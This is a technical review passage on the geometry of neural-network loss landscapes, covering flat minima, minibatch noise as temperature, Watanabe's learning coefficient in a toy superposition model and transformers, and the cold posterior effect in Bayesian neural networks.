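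Both results depend on a rule for discarding small curvatures. About 10% of the computed curvatures were slightly negative, and others were just above zero. These could be rounding errors, signs of a saddle point (where the loss falls in some directions) or truly flat directions. Zhang and colleagues used the magnitude of the most negative curvature as an estimate of the numerical error and discarded every curvature below it. The rule removes the flattest directions, which contribute most to a valley's volume. Keeping a single curvature of 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the total entropy, so a small difference in the cutoff can make two similar valleys look different.

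A more basic limit is that every solution compared had zero training error, because Zhang and colleagues chose only 500 images so that the network could fit all of them. With no difference in energy, the wider solution has the lower free energy at any positive temperature. The experiment therefore tested whether SGD prefers wider minima, but not whether it can favour a wide minimum with a higher loss over a narrow one with a lower loss. Testing that would require solutions with different training losses, and a range of batch sizes or amounts of data to show where the preference changes.

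### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection to measuring width in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectifiers, units that pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights into a layer of rectifiers and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output, but it divides the curvatures for the first group by four and multiplies those for the second group by four.

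The effect is easiest to see with two weights and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature of the loss across it is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function and so have the same test error.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, many curvatures can become large at once. They also prove that in a network with one layer of rectifiers, every minimum lies in a connected region of nearly equal loss with infinite volume, apart from trivial cases where a whole layer of weights is zero. This is a serious problem for any account based on volume, because infinite volumes cannot be compared. A prior that favours small weights avoids this problem by giving very large weights little probability,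 but in the airplane experiment the corresponding penalty had a coefficient of only 10⁻⁷.

Zhang and colleagues (2018) answer this objection by basing their entropy on the product of all the curvatures, which they say does not depend on how one parameterises the network. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that the product does depend on the parameterisation. A change of coordinates that stretches volumes by some factor divides the product by the square of that factor. The product stays the same only if one also keeps track of how the change affects distances.

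Zhang and colleagues' network has 100 weights in its fourth matrix and 20 in its fifth. If every curvature were positive, doubling the weights in the fourth and halving those in the fifth would raise the entropy per weight by 0.042 without changing any output. At a temperature of 2.64, that increase counts as much as a 0.11 drop in loss per image. This problem with coordinates affects the entropy on its own but not the full Bayesian calculation, where a change of coordinates also changes the prior density and the two effects cancel.

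Their second reply is more persuasive. They studied a network with two layers of weights, no rectifiers, 10 inputs, 7 hidden units and only 5 training examples. Here too, solutions with higher entropy had lower test error. In such a network, gradient descent with small steps preserves the difference between the summed squares of the two layers' weights. The layers usually start at about the same size, so training never reaches the lopsided copies that Dinh and colleagues describe. When the researchers started with unbalanced layers instead, test error's correlation with entropy weakened, but its correlation with the overall size of the weights did not.

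This suggests that width was a proxy for small weights. Five examples leave five of the ten input directions unconstrained, and any weight left in those directions from the random start adds error on new data.

The rescaling objection therefore weakens the claim that width explains test error more than the claim that SGD favours wide valleys, because SGD takes all its steps in one fixed set of coordinates. Later work also casts doubt on the link between width and test error. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that the flattest solutions do well on new data in some settings, but in others some of the flattest solutions do badly. In some of these other settings, algorithms designed to find flat solutions still found ones that did well. SGD does not always favour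 wide valleys either, and in at least one solvable model it moves toward sharper solutions.

### Directions with no curvature

The Laplace expansion fails when a curvature is zero, because the entropy becomes infinite. When data are plentiful, 67 of the 77 directions in the two-layer network just described are perfectly flat at every minimum. With five examples, only five curvatures are nonzero, and Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy from those five alone.

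They accept that a proper treatment needs the volume of the whole valley, including its shape beyond the quadratic approximation. For degenerate minima, a corrected free energy uses the learning coefficient in place of a sum over curvatures. They note that training often stops at a saddle point, where the expansion does not apply.

### Matching SGD without noise

If noise leads SGD to good solutions, removing it should make the solutions worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on the full CIFAR-10 task. SGD with batches of 128 classified 95.70% of the held-out images correctly. When they kept the same settings but computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images, accuracy fell to 75.42%.

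They then changed the full-batch training in stages. Training for 3,000 steps instead of 300, with a more gradual learning-rate schedule, brought accuracy to 87.36%. Limiting the length of each gradient raised it to 93.85%. Finally, they doubled the learning rate and added a penalty on the squared gradients of fixed blocks of images, which raised accuracy to 95.68%, matching SGD.

These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. To remove that randomness too, the researchers prepared ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on this fixed set. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

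The entropic loss uses the same penalty to represent the effect of SGD's finite, noisy steps. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch runs therefore added one effect of minibatches to the energy and set the temperature to zero. Cross-sections of the loss were also flatter after the changes, so a network can reach flat regions and low test error without random motion.

Minibatch noise may still matter in ordinary SGD, where no one adds the penalty by hand. Simple noise was a poor substitute for minibatches. Full-batch training with the original settings reached 61.41% with one kind of added noise and 79.25% with another. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the structure of the noise matters as well as its size, though these figures are for test accuracy, not width.

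### Fluctuations that no single temperature explains

At a single temperature T, the variance of the weights along a direction with curvature c is T/c, so the weights vary most in the flattest directions. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite, with the weights varying least in the flattest directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tracked the 2,500 weights between those layers late in training. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the directions in which the weights moved most over ten passes through the data.

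Along each of these directions, they measured the width of the region where the loss stayed below about 2.7 times its value at the solution. At several learning rates and batch sizes, the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of this width, so a direction twice as wide had about a sixteenth of the variance. In equilibrium at a single temperature, it would have had four times the variance.

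Their explanation is that each minibatch pulls the weights toward the minimum of its own loss function, which is in a slightly different place for each minibatch. The pull is stronger in steep directions. A calculation based on this idea gives the right sign but an exponent of 2 instead of 4.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of the original result to the method, arguing that principal component analysis of a run of limited length produces spurious patterns. They instead measured variance along the directions of the curvature matrix. In steep directions, the variance was about the same regardless of curvature, as expected if the noise variance is proportional to curvature. Flatter directions had less variance only below a certain curvature.

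They attribute that decrease to the way SGD draws its examples. Training normally uses every example once before repeating any, so the errors of the minibatch gradients sum to zero over a full pass, as long as the weights barely change. In a steep direction, the weights return to the minimum before the errors can cancel. In a flat direction, the errors accumulate over many steps and mostly cancel. Accounting for this in a small convolutional network reduced the predicted fluctuations in the loss by 62% compared with a calculation that assumed equal variance in all directions.

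The two studies disagree about steep directions, but neither finds the variance T/c that a Gibbs distribution with one temperature would have, so the noise does not sample each valley according to its volume.

### When training settles on a valley

Most of this work concerns weights that have already settled near a minimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked when SGD settles into a particular minimum. They trained a small network on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. At a series of points during training, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, the copy descends to the bottom of the valley it already occupies, so its endpoint identifies that valley.

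Over 20 runs, copies made later ended up in flatter valleys with lower test loss. SGD had therefore been moving between valleys during training. The researchers measured flatness from the ten largest curvatures. They acknowledge that rescaling accounts for some of the flattening after a copy is made, but argue that it affects all the copies in a similar way.

To find when the movement stops, they compared which test images each endpoint misclassified. They defined the freezing time as the earliest point after which all the endpoints make nearly the same mistakes. Under most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

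They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs at each setting, all from the same initial weights. The freezing time, multiplied by the learning rate to account for step size, increased with minibatch noise. Noisier runs also ended further apart and in flatter valleys on average. Test accuracy changed little on this easy task, although the best run at each setting tended to be more accurate when the noise was stronger.

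Yang and colleagues' mathematical model suggests an explanation other than the obvious one, that stronger noise gives entropy more weight. The model has a steep valley and a flat valley of equal depth, with noise variance proportional to curvature, so the steep valley is hotter and easier to leave. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises.

At any fixed stage of training, more noise *weakens* the preference for the flat valley. Suppose the barrier has height 1 and the temperature is 0.2 in the steep valley and 0.1 in the flat one. Ignoring constant factors, escape takes e⁵ steps from the steep valley and e¹⁰ from the flat one, which is about 150 times as long. If more noise doubles both temperatures, the ratio drops to about 12.

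The final result is the opposite because stronger noise lets the network keep crossing the barrier until a later stage, when the barrier is higher and the preference for the flat valley has had longer to grow. In their approximate solution, this effect outweighs the opposing one, but the net effect is modest. If one valley has half the curvature of the other, doubling the noise multiplies the odds of ending in the flatter valley by about 1.4.

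On this account, noise leads to flat solutions because it delays the network getting stuck. The result therefore depends on the course of training, which an equilibrium free energy does not include. The model also gives both valleys the same depth, and separate SGD runs in the experiment ended in different valleys with zero training error. As in the airplane experiment, the wide and narrow solutions fit the training data equally well.

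## The toy model of superposition: five features or six

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, handles flat directions by basing the free energy on the learning coefficient instead of on curvatures. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) applied it to a network with 18 weights, small enough for its loss to have an exact formula. The network can represent five features well or six features less well, and which is more probable depends on the amount of data. They argue that Zhang and colleagues misused the Laplace expansion in their 2018 free energy, and that Watanabe's formula is the correct version for neural networks.

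### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Take a loss K(w) whose lowest value is zero, and let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings with a loss below ε. If K is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, matters much less, and c is a constant.

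*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an example with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the loss a²b². This loss is zero along both axes, so the weights with loss at most ε form a cross. The cross has area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. For the bowl-shaped loss a² + b², the corresponding area is πε, so λ = 1. The cross has 42 times the area of the bowl's region at ε = 0.01 and more than 700 times at ε = 0.0001.

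Both curvatures of a²b² are zero where the axes meet. Halving the number of curved directions would give λ = 0 there, but calculating λ from the volume still gives ½. The two methods agree when the loss rises quadratically in every direction that is not perfectly flat.

Now suppose that L is the negative log probability per example and that there are n examples. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL) times the prior. Most of this integral comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and these occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the solution, and minus its logarithm is

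F = nL + λ ln n.

Watanabe proved this formula under technical conditions, with a smaller correction of −(m − 1) ln ln n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Dividing by n gives L − TS, with T = 1/n and S = −λ ln n, so more data again acts like a lower temperature. Doubling the number of examples doubles the weight of any difference in loss but adds only λ ln 2 to the penalty λ ln n.

A degenerate solution with a higher loss can therefore be the more probable one when data are scarce. If we ignore constants, the free energies of two solutions cross when n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, has an expected error of about λ/n on new data.

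### Arrows in a plane

The network is a simplified version of one that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It compresses six input numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. In each example, only one of the six is nonzero, and its value x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each feature i has an arrow Wᵢ in the plane and a bias bᵢ. When feature i has the value x, the two compressed numbers are the coordinates of xWᵢ. Output j is x(Wⱼ·Wᵢ) + bⱼ, or zero if that sum is negative. Two arrows don't interfere if they are at least 90° apart, but at most four arrows can all be that far apart. With five or six, some arrows are closer together and interfere, and negative biases suppress some of the interference.

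Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when the arrows form certain regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows have length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, and the sixth feature has no arrow. An active feature with value x produces 1.37x − 0.28 at its own output, and the outputs for its two neighbours are also positive when x is above 0.67. The squared error, summed over the outputs, averages 0.016 for these five features. For the sixth feature, the network always outputs zero, and the error averages 0.333.

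The hexagon has six arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. Feature values below 0.35 produce no output, and values above 0.71 interfere with neighbouring features. The average error is 0.048 for every feature, three times the pentagon's error on the five features it represents, but the hexagon represents all six.

In these solutions, λ is half the number of curved directions. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the hexagon's 18 weight directions are curved and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth bias can take any negative value, and the sixth arrow can move slightly without activating any additional output. This makes three more directions flat and lowers λ to 7. Another version of the pentagon has a sixth bias of exactly 1/12, so the network always outputs the missing feature's average value.

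| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

### The crossing sample size

The pentagon is the poor solution and the hexagon the good one. The difference in loss is 0.02055 and the difference in λ is 1.5. Chen and colleagues also include one constant, which comes from the prior. They used a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, and the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases make it less probable in advance. This adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The crossing is then the solution of

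0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75,

which is n = 601. At 600 examples, the pentagon's advantage in volume is a factor of 600^1.5, or about 14,700, and the prior multiplies that by 16. The hexagon's better fit is worth a factor of exp(0.02055 × 600), or about 226,000, which almost exactly cancels the pentagon's advantage.

But this calculation omits a factor of ½. The paper gives each example a probability proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), while the losses in the table are squared errors without the ½, so the free energy should contain nL/2 instead of nL. With this correction, the hexagon's better fit at 600 examples favours it by a factor of only 476, and the crossing moves to more than twice as many examples.

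| Loss term | Crossing without the prior constant | Crossing with the prior constant |
|---|---|---|
| nL, as in the paper | 445 | 601 |
| nL/2, as the stated probabilities require | 1,010 | 1,317 |

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior to find where the change actually happens. For each value of n, they generated ten data sets and ran six Monte Carlo chains on each. They classified each sampled network by the number of arrows at the corners of the outline and the number of positive biases. The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. They also inspected clusters of samples at 500, 700 and 1,000 examples to confirm that the networks resembled the polygons.

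The sampled change is good evidence that a degenerate solution with a higher loss can dominate when data are scarce and stop dominating when data are plentiful. The close match with 601 is weaker evidence for the formula. With the ½ restored, a crossing at 650 would require the remaining constants to favour the hexagon by a factor of about 330 in volume. That is not implausible, since it amounts to a factor of 1.38 for each of 18 weights. The paper's constant also leaves out how steep the curved directions are and how far the flat ones extend. Alternatively, the sampling code may have omitted the ½, although the paper gives the same probabilities for the sampler.

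Below about 400 examples, many samples did not clearly belong to any polygon. Sampling also failed with 4,000 examples, where the temperature was so low that even an algorithm designed to reach equilibrium got stuck in metastable states. Most chains started near the pentagon with a constant guess and rarely left it, and only one was seen to reach the hexagon from elsewhere.

### What SGD does instead

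Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started the runs close to squares, in which four features have arrows, so that training would pass through several solutions with high loss. They started another 400 runs from networks sampled from the posterior at 100 examples.

The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the known polygons, and then dropped suddenly. One sequence went from a square to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a constant guess. The estimated λ rose sharply at each drop, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

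To estimate λ during training, the researchers used a method that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on the T/2 that each curved direction of a quadratic valley adds to the average loss. Since λ is half the number of curved directions, the total increase is λT. The procedure is as follows:

1. Starting from the trained weights w*, take noisy gradient steps that sample a Gibbs distribution at temperature T, usually (ln n)/n. An extra pull toward w* keeps the samples nearby.
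2. Average the loss of the samples and subtract the loss at w*.
3. Divide the difference by T.

The estimate does not require the valley to be quadratic, but it does depend on the sampler's settings. At the most degenerate squares it was negative, which is impossible for the true λ. The researchers found that it still ordered the polygons correctly.

These results led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts between the same two solutions at some number of examples. For most of the changes they saw, the calculated free energies do cross. For two changes between highly degenerate squares, the crossing would occur at so few examples that the calculation was inconclusive.

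If constants are ignored, any change that lowers the loss and raises λ has a crossing at some n. The hypothesis therefore amounts to little more than the claim that λ rises when SGD lowers the loss. It doesn't predict when in training the change will happen, or that SGD will make every change the posterior makes.

Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. With 1,000 training examples, hexagons were the most common solution in the posterior samples, followed by pentagons and then by pentagons with a constant guess. Yet SGD runs that left the pentagon went to the version with a constant guess, the rarest of the three. They suggest that the hexagon may be too far away or behind too high a barrier, and that the change may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

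The free directions that give the pentagon its low λ also make it hard for SGD to leave. While the sixth arrow is very short and its bias is negative, the sixth output stays at zero for every input. The gradient on that arrow and bias is then exactly zero for every example, so minibatch noise can't move them.

The learning rate and batch size were also the same throughout the runs that started from squares, so the experiment doesn't show whether more noise would have kept SGD at the more degenerate polygons for longer, as it should if the noise acted as a temperature.

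### When noise disappears in flat directions

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies this kind of trapping in models with one or two weights. Each model multiplies its input by a slope that depends on the weights, and the labels contain random noise. The experiments compare the weights that many SGD runs reach with the weights where the posterior concentrates.

In one dimension, the loss had a sharp quadratic minimum and a degenerate one. With a large enough learning rate, almost every run left the sharp minimum for the degenerate one, and the fraction still there fell exponentially with time. The escape rate depended much more on the learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum than on the batch size. When both minima were degenerate, the posterior still concentrated on the more degenerate one, but no run that started near the other left it.

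The two-dimensional experiments removed the barrier. All the points on a line had the lowest possible loss, and one of them was more degenerate than the rest. The posterior concentrated on that point as data accumulated. Whether SGD moved toward it depended on how the loss rose beside the line:

- If the loss rose quadratically, noise kept pushing the weights off the line. Beside the line, the loss sloped toward the most degenerate point, so the runs zigzagged along it, slowing down as they approached.
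- If the loss rose more slowly than quadratically in every direction, the runs stopped when they reached the line and their distance from the most degenerate point stayed constant.

The gradient on a single example is the error on that example times the rate at which the slope changes with the weights. Because the labels are noisy, the error does not vanish. If the slope changes in proportion to the distance from the line, the gradient on a single example is not zero even on the line, and the noise continues. If the slope changes as the square of the distance, its rate of change is zero on the line, so every example has zero gradient there. A low λ can attract the posterior and stop SGD from moving for the same reason.

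Constant noise of equal strength in all directions does not have this problem. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics among zero-loss solutions in the low-temperature limit. On the loss a²b², a point on either axis at distance a from the crossing drifts toward the crossing at a rate proportional to 1/a. The drift comes from the changing width of the valley, and Di Carlo and colleagues' formula for this force gives T/a here.

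Larsson shows a similar result for any analytic loss. The solutions fall into layers by degeneracy, and a process that describes the limiting motion within a layer can leave it only by entering a more degenerate layer or reaching the edge of the region studied. He leaves open whether the Langevin dynamics converges to this process. The result also doesn't cover noise that follows the curvature, as minibatch noise often does, or networks with rectifiers, whose outputs are not analytic. All the solutions have zero loss, so the result concerns only the effect of entropy, not its competition with energy.

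### The same trade in transformers

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a tradeoff in transformers that looks much like the one between the pentagon and the hexagon. In their main experiments, they trained networks with up to 2.65 million weights to continue sequences of numerical input-output pairs. A hidden rule of eight coefficients linked the inputs to the outputs in each sequence, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. Each rule came from a fixed list of M rules.

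A network can do this either by using ridge regression, a general statistical method that works for any rule, or by memorising the list of M rules and working out which one best fits the sequence. Memorising gives a lower training loss for every finite M, though the advantage shrinks as M grows. Ridge regression is the poorer solution by training loss, but it has the lower test error on rules outside the list.

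When M was small, the networks went straight to memorising. For M between about 16 and 128, they approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their error on new rules fell before rising again. With 362 rules or more, they settled on ridge regression.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with Watanabe's formula, treating longer training as if it were more data. They expect the λ of the memorising solution to rise with M. On a short list, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the formula never favours ridge regression. On longer lists, memorising should have the higher λ and a smaller advantage in loss, so the formula should favour ridge regression at first and then memorising, with the switch coming later as M grows. Their estimates mostly agree with this. The estimated λ of memorising networks rose with M and passed ridge regression's at about the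 value of M where the detour began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules.

The networks with long lists are harder to explain. According to the formula, memorising should always win eventually, because its loss is lower. The researchers could not tell whether these networks had not trained for long enough, lacked the capacity to memorise so many rules, or departed from Bayesian behaviour in some other way.

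*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) had already tracked the estimated λ in a two-layer language model and in networks trained on the same regression task, and used changes in λ to help divide training into stages. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's.

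The agent was a convolutional network that moved a mouse toward cheese on an 11×11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. In one typical training run, the agent first moved up or left at random, then went to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each time its behaviour changed, the regret dropped and the estimated λ rose.

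During the last stage, though, the estimated λ gradually fell in every run, while the regret hardly changed. That fits a slow drift toward more degenerate weights that produce the same behaviour. So λ does not always increase during training.

### Measuring λ in language models

Nobody knows the true λ for large language models, so researchers have had to test the estimates indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used the idea that a degenerate network should tolerate less precise weights. They compressed Pythia, a family of publicly available language models, at many points in training and in sizes up to 6.9 billion weights, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. They then measured how far they could compress the models before the loss rose by a set amount.

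Models with a higher estimated λ generally tolerated less compression. When compression meant storing the weights with fewer bits, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. The estimates are therefore informative about how precisely the weights must be set, but the correlation doesn't establish that they equal the exponent in Watanabe's formula.

A more direct check gives reason for doubt. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined a Pythia model with a billion weights at 154 points in training. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to keep the predictions intact, the samples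 reflected almost nothing but the pull.

Even a sampler that stays close can miss some curved directions. In a quadratic valley, a direction contributes about ½ to the estimate if its curvature is well above a threshold set by the temperature and the strength of the pull, and almost nothing if its curvature is below that threshold. The estimate therefore counts directions that are steep at a chosen scale, whereas the true λ describes the limit as that scale shrinks to zero. Ji and colleagues handled this by restricting the samples to a region where the predictions were preserved and calculating how much of each estimate came from curvature alone.

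### From the posterior to gradient descent

The main gap is that Watanabe proved his theorem for Bayesian inference, not for the algorithms that train networks. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD an open challenge. In some solvable models, SGD's stationary distribution is entirely different from the posterior.

Levine lists the opposing staircases as an open problem and suggests starting with deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations that describe how these networks train, for suitable starting weights. The network learns one component of the task at a time, beginning with the strongest. Each component grows along an S-shaped curve, and if the components are far enough apart in strength, the loss falls in steps.

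This solution applies to gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and no noise. The loss can therefore fall in a staircase even at zero temperature, where entropy plays no part. In such a network, simple solutions appear first because the weights start small and the strongest components grow fastest. The staircases in the polygon network and the transformers could have a similar cause, so they are not enough to show that noise made the degenerate solutions more probable.

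Even the claim that the learning coefficient rises at each step of training needs a better definition of the coefficient. The coefficient describes the volume around a minimum, but the loss of a deep linear network plateaus near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. The usual definition fails there because the volume of nearby weights with a loss below the saddle's does not shrink to zero. Levine suggests instead measuring the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. No one has proved that the exponent of that volume rises at each step, even for deep linear networks.

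## Image classifiers sampled at a chosen temperature

Researchers can avoid the gap between SGD and the posterior by sampling networks from a Gibbs distribution at a temperature they choose. In 2020, image classifiers sampled at the temperature Bayes' rule prescribes did worse on new images than classifiers sampled at much lower temperatures. This puzzling result is called the cold posterior effect. The most general recent explanation is that the effect appears when the sampled networks fit their training data too loosely, which can happen for several reasons.

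### The tempered posterior

Let E(w) be the training loss of a weight setting w, measured as a negative log probability and summed over all the examples, and let π(w) be the prior. The tempered posterior adds a temperature to Bayes' rule:

p(w) ∝ π(w) exp(−E(w)/T).

E is the total loss over all 50,000 images, so T = 1 corresponds to a temperature of 1/50,000, or 0.00002, for the average loss.

T = 1 is the textbook choice because it applies Bayes' rule unchanged. If the prior and the model correctly describe how the data arose, averaging the predictions of networks drawn at T = 1 gives the best expected predictions. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every example ten times.

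At very high temperatures the data have no influence, so the samples come from the prior. A kind of solution is therefore numerous if random draws from the prior often produce it, and its entropy is the logarithm of its prior probability. Suppose a good solution's loss is 0.1 lower per image than a poor one's, or 5,000 lower over 50,000 images. If the poor solution's valley is 10% wider in each of 100,000 directions and the prior is about equally dense in both valleys, the poor solution has about 9,530 more entropy. The crossing temperature is then 5,000/9,530, or about 0.52, so the poor solution is more probable at T = 1 and the good one at T = 0.1.

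Many experiments use a slightly different version, the cold posterior, which raises the prior to the power 1/T as well. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that with a Gaussian prior of variance σ², this is the same as a tempered posterior with prior variance Tσ². One can also treat E(w) − ln π(w) as the energy and measure entropy by plain volume. This energy, which I will call the penalised loss, is the same at every temperature.

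### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled cold posteriors for two tasks. The first was classifying CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, using 50,000 training images. The second was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers, using 20,000 training reviews. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1.

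Their sampler was a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum and minibatches. The step size fell from high to low in repeated cycles, and they saved one network at the end of each cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. For CIFAR-10 they averaged the predicted probabilities of 27 networks.

At T = 1, this average classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Below T = 0.1, both the accuracy and the likelihood of the test labels were clearly better than at T = 1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged networks did better than SGD. On the film reviews, accuracy was 82% at T = 1, and temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best. The comparison with SGD is less fair for the reviews, because the SGD result was the best test score from any point in training.

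Wenzel and colleagues looked for faults in the sampler. On small synthetic problems whose labels came from a network drawn from the prior, T = 1 was best, as theory requires. Their sampler also agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method that simulates a particle rolling over the loss surface and corrects for numerical errors. On CIFAR-10, a temperature below 1 was best at every batch size from 32 to 256. They also estimated the gain from sampling infinitely many networks at T = 1, and it was too small to close the gap with lower temperatures.

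### Does entropy outweigh fit?

Wenzel and colleagues reported only test performance, not how the training loss changed with temperature. Their design still isolates the effect of entropy to some extent, because the penalised loss was the same at every temperature. If the sampler reached equilibrium, raising T only gave more weight to volume, so the average penalised loss must rise with T, at a rate equal to its variance divided by T². But the test results don't show how much of that rise came from a worse fit to the training labels and how much from the prior term.

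In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, Baldock and Marzari (2019) measured training loss directly. They sampled networks with 10,690 weights, trained on 50, 500 or 5,000 handwritten digits, at 112 temperatures between 0.01 and 100. Samplers at neighbouring temperatures periodically exchanged weights, which helped the colder ones escape from valleys in the loss. The prior was uniform inside a box, so entropy was the logarithm of volume in weight space.

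Poor solutions took over as the temperature rose. The training loss was close to zero at low temperatures, but at high temperatures it was higher than the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability. The box was 50 times wider than the usual range of starting weights, and a typical network inside it can be confidently wrong about many images.

The test loss, however, was lowest at about T = 1 with 50 or 500 images and above T = 1 with 5,000. These figures are averages of individual networks' losses, whereas Wenzel and colleagues averaged predictions across networks before computing the loss.

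The difference matters because averaging can hide a poor fit. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that single networks sampled by HMC at T = 1 fit the training data less well than SGD solutions. On clean handwritten digits, all methods had similar test accuracy. With strong noise added to the test images, a network trained with SGD still classified nearly 60% correctly, compared with about 20% for a single network sampled at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 eliminated this difference in accuracy.

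Zambon and colleagues report that test performance was best at intermediate temperatures, where it was comparable to that of SGD. A looser fit to the training data can therefore improve or worsen performance on new data, depending on how loose it is.

### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and shifted the CIFAR-10 images during training, a practice called data augmentation. The network saw many versions of each image, but the formula for the posterior was still based on 50,000 examples. Izmailov and colleagues argued that data augmentation was the main cause of the effect. If the altered images amount to extra data, the posterior should be narrower than the formula makes it, and lowering the temperature narrows it.

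They tested this with Wenzel and colleagues' code and got the following test accuracies on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using the other images in the batch, while filter response normalisation treats each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
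| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation but lowered it without. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation, and measured accuracy of 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, with almost no difference in the likelihood of the test labels. Without augmentation, then, cooling reduced accuracy in one experiment but not the other, and brought no large benefit in either.

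Izmailov and colleagues also sampled the posterior at T = 1 with HMC, using 512 specialised processors and no augmentation. On CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data with SGD. HMC reached 89.6% accuracy, against 83.4% for one SGD network and 88.5% for an average of 50 SGD networks. SGD with augmentation had reached 92.2% in the earlier study, so the HMC result shows that sampling at T = 1 can beat SGD when neither uses augmentation, but not that it can replace the best ordinary training.

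They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood. This contradicts the 2020 result on the same task, which did not use augmentation. Using the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, well above the figure reported in 2020.

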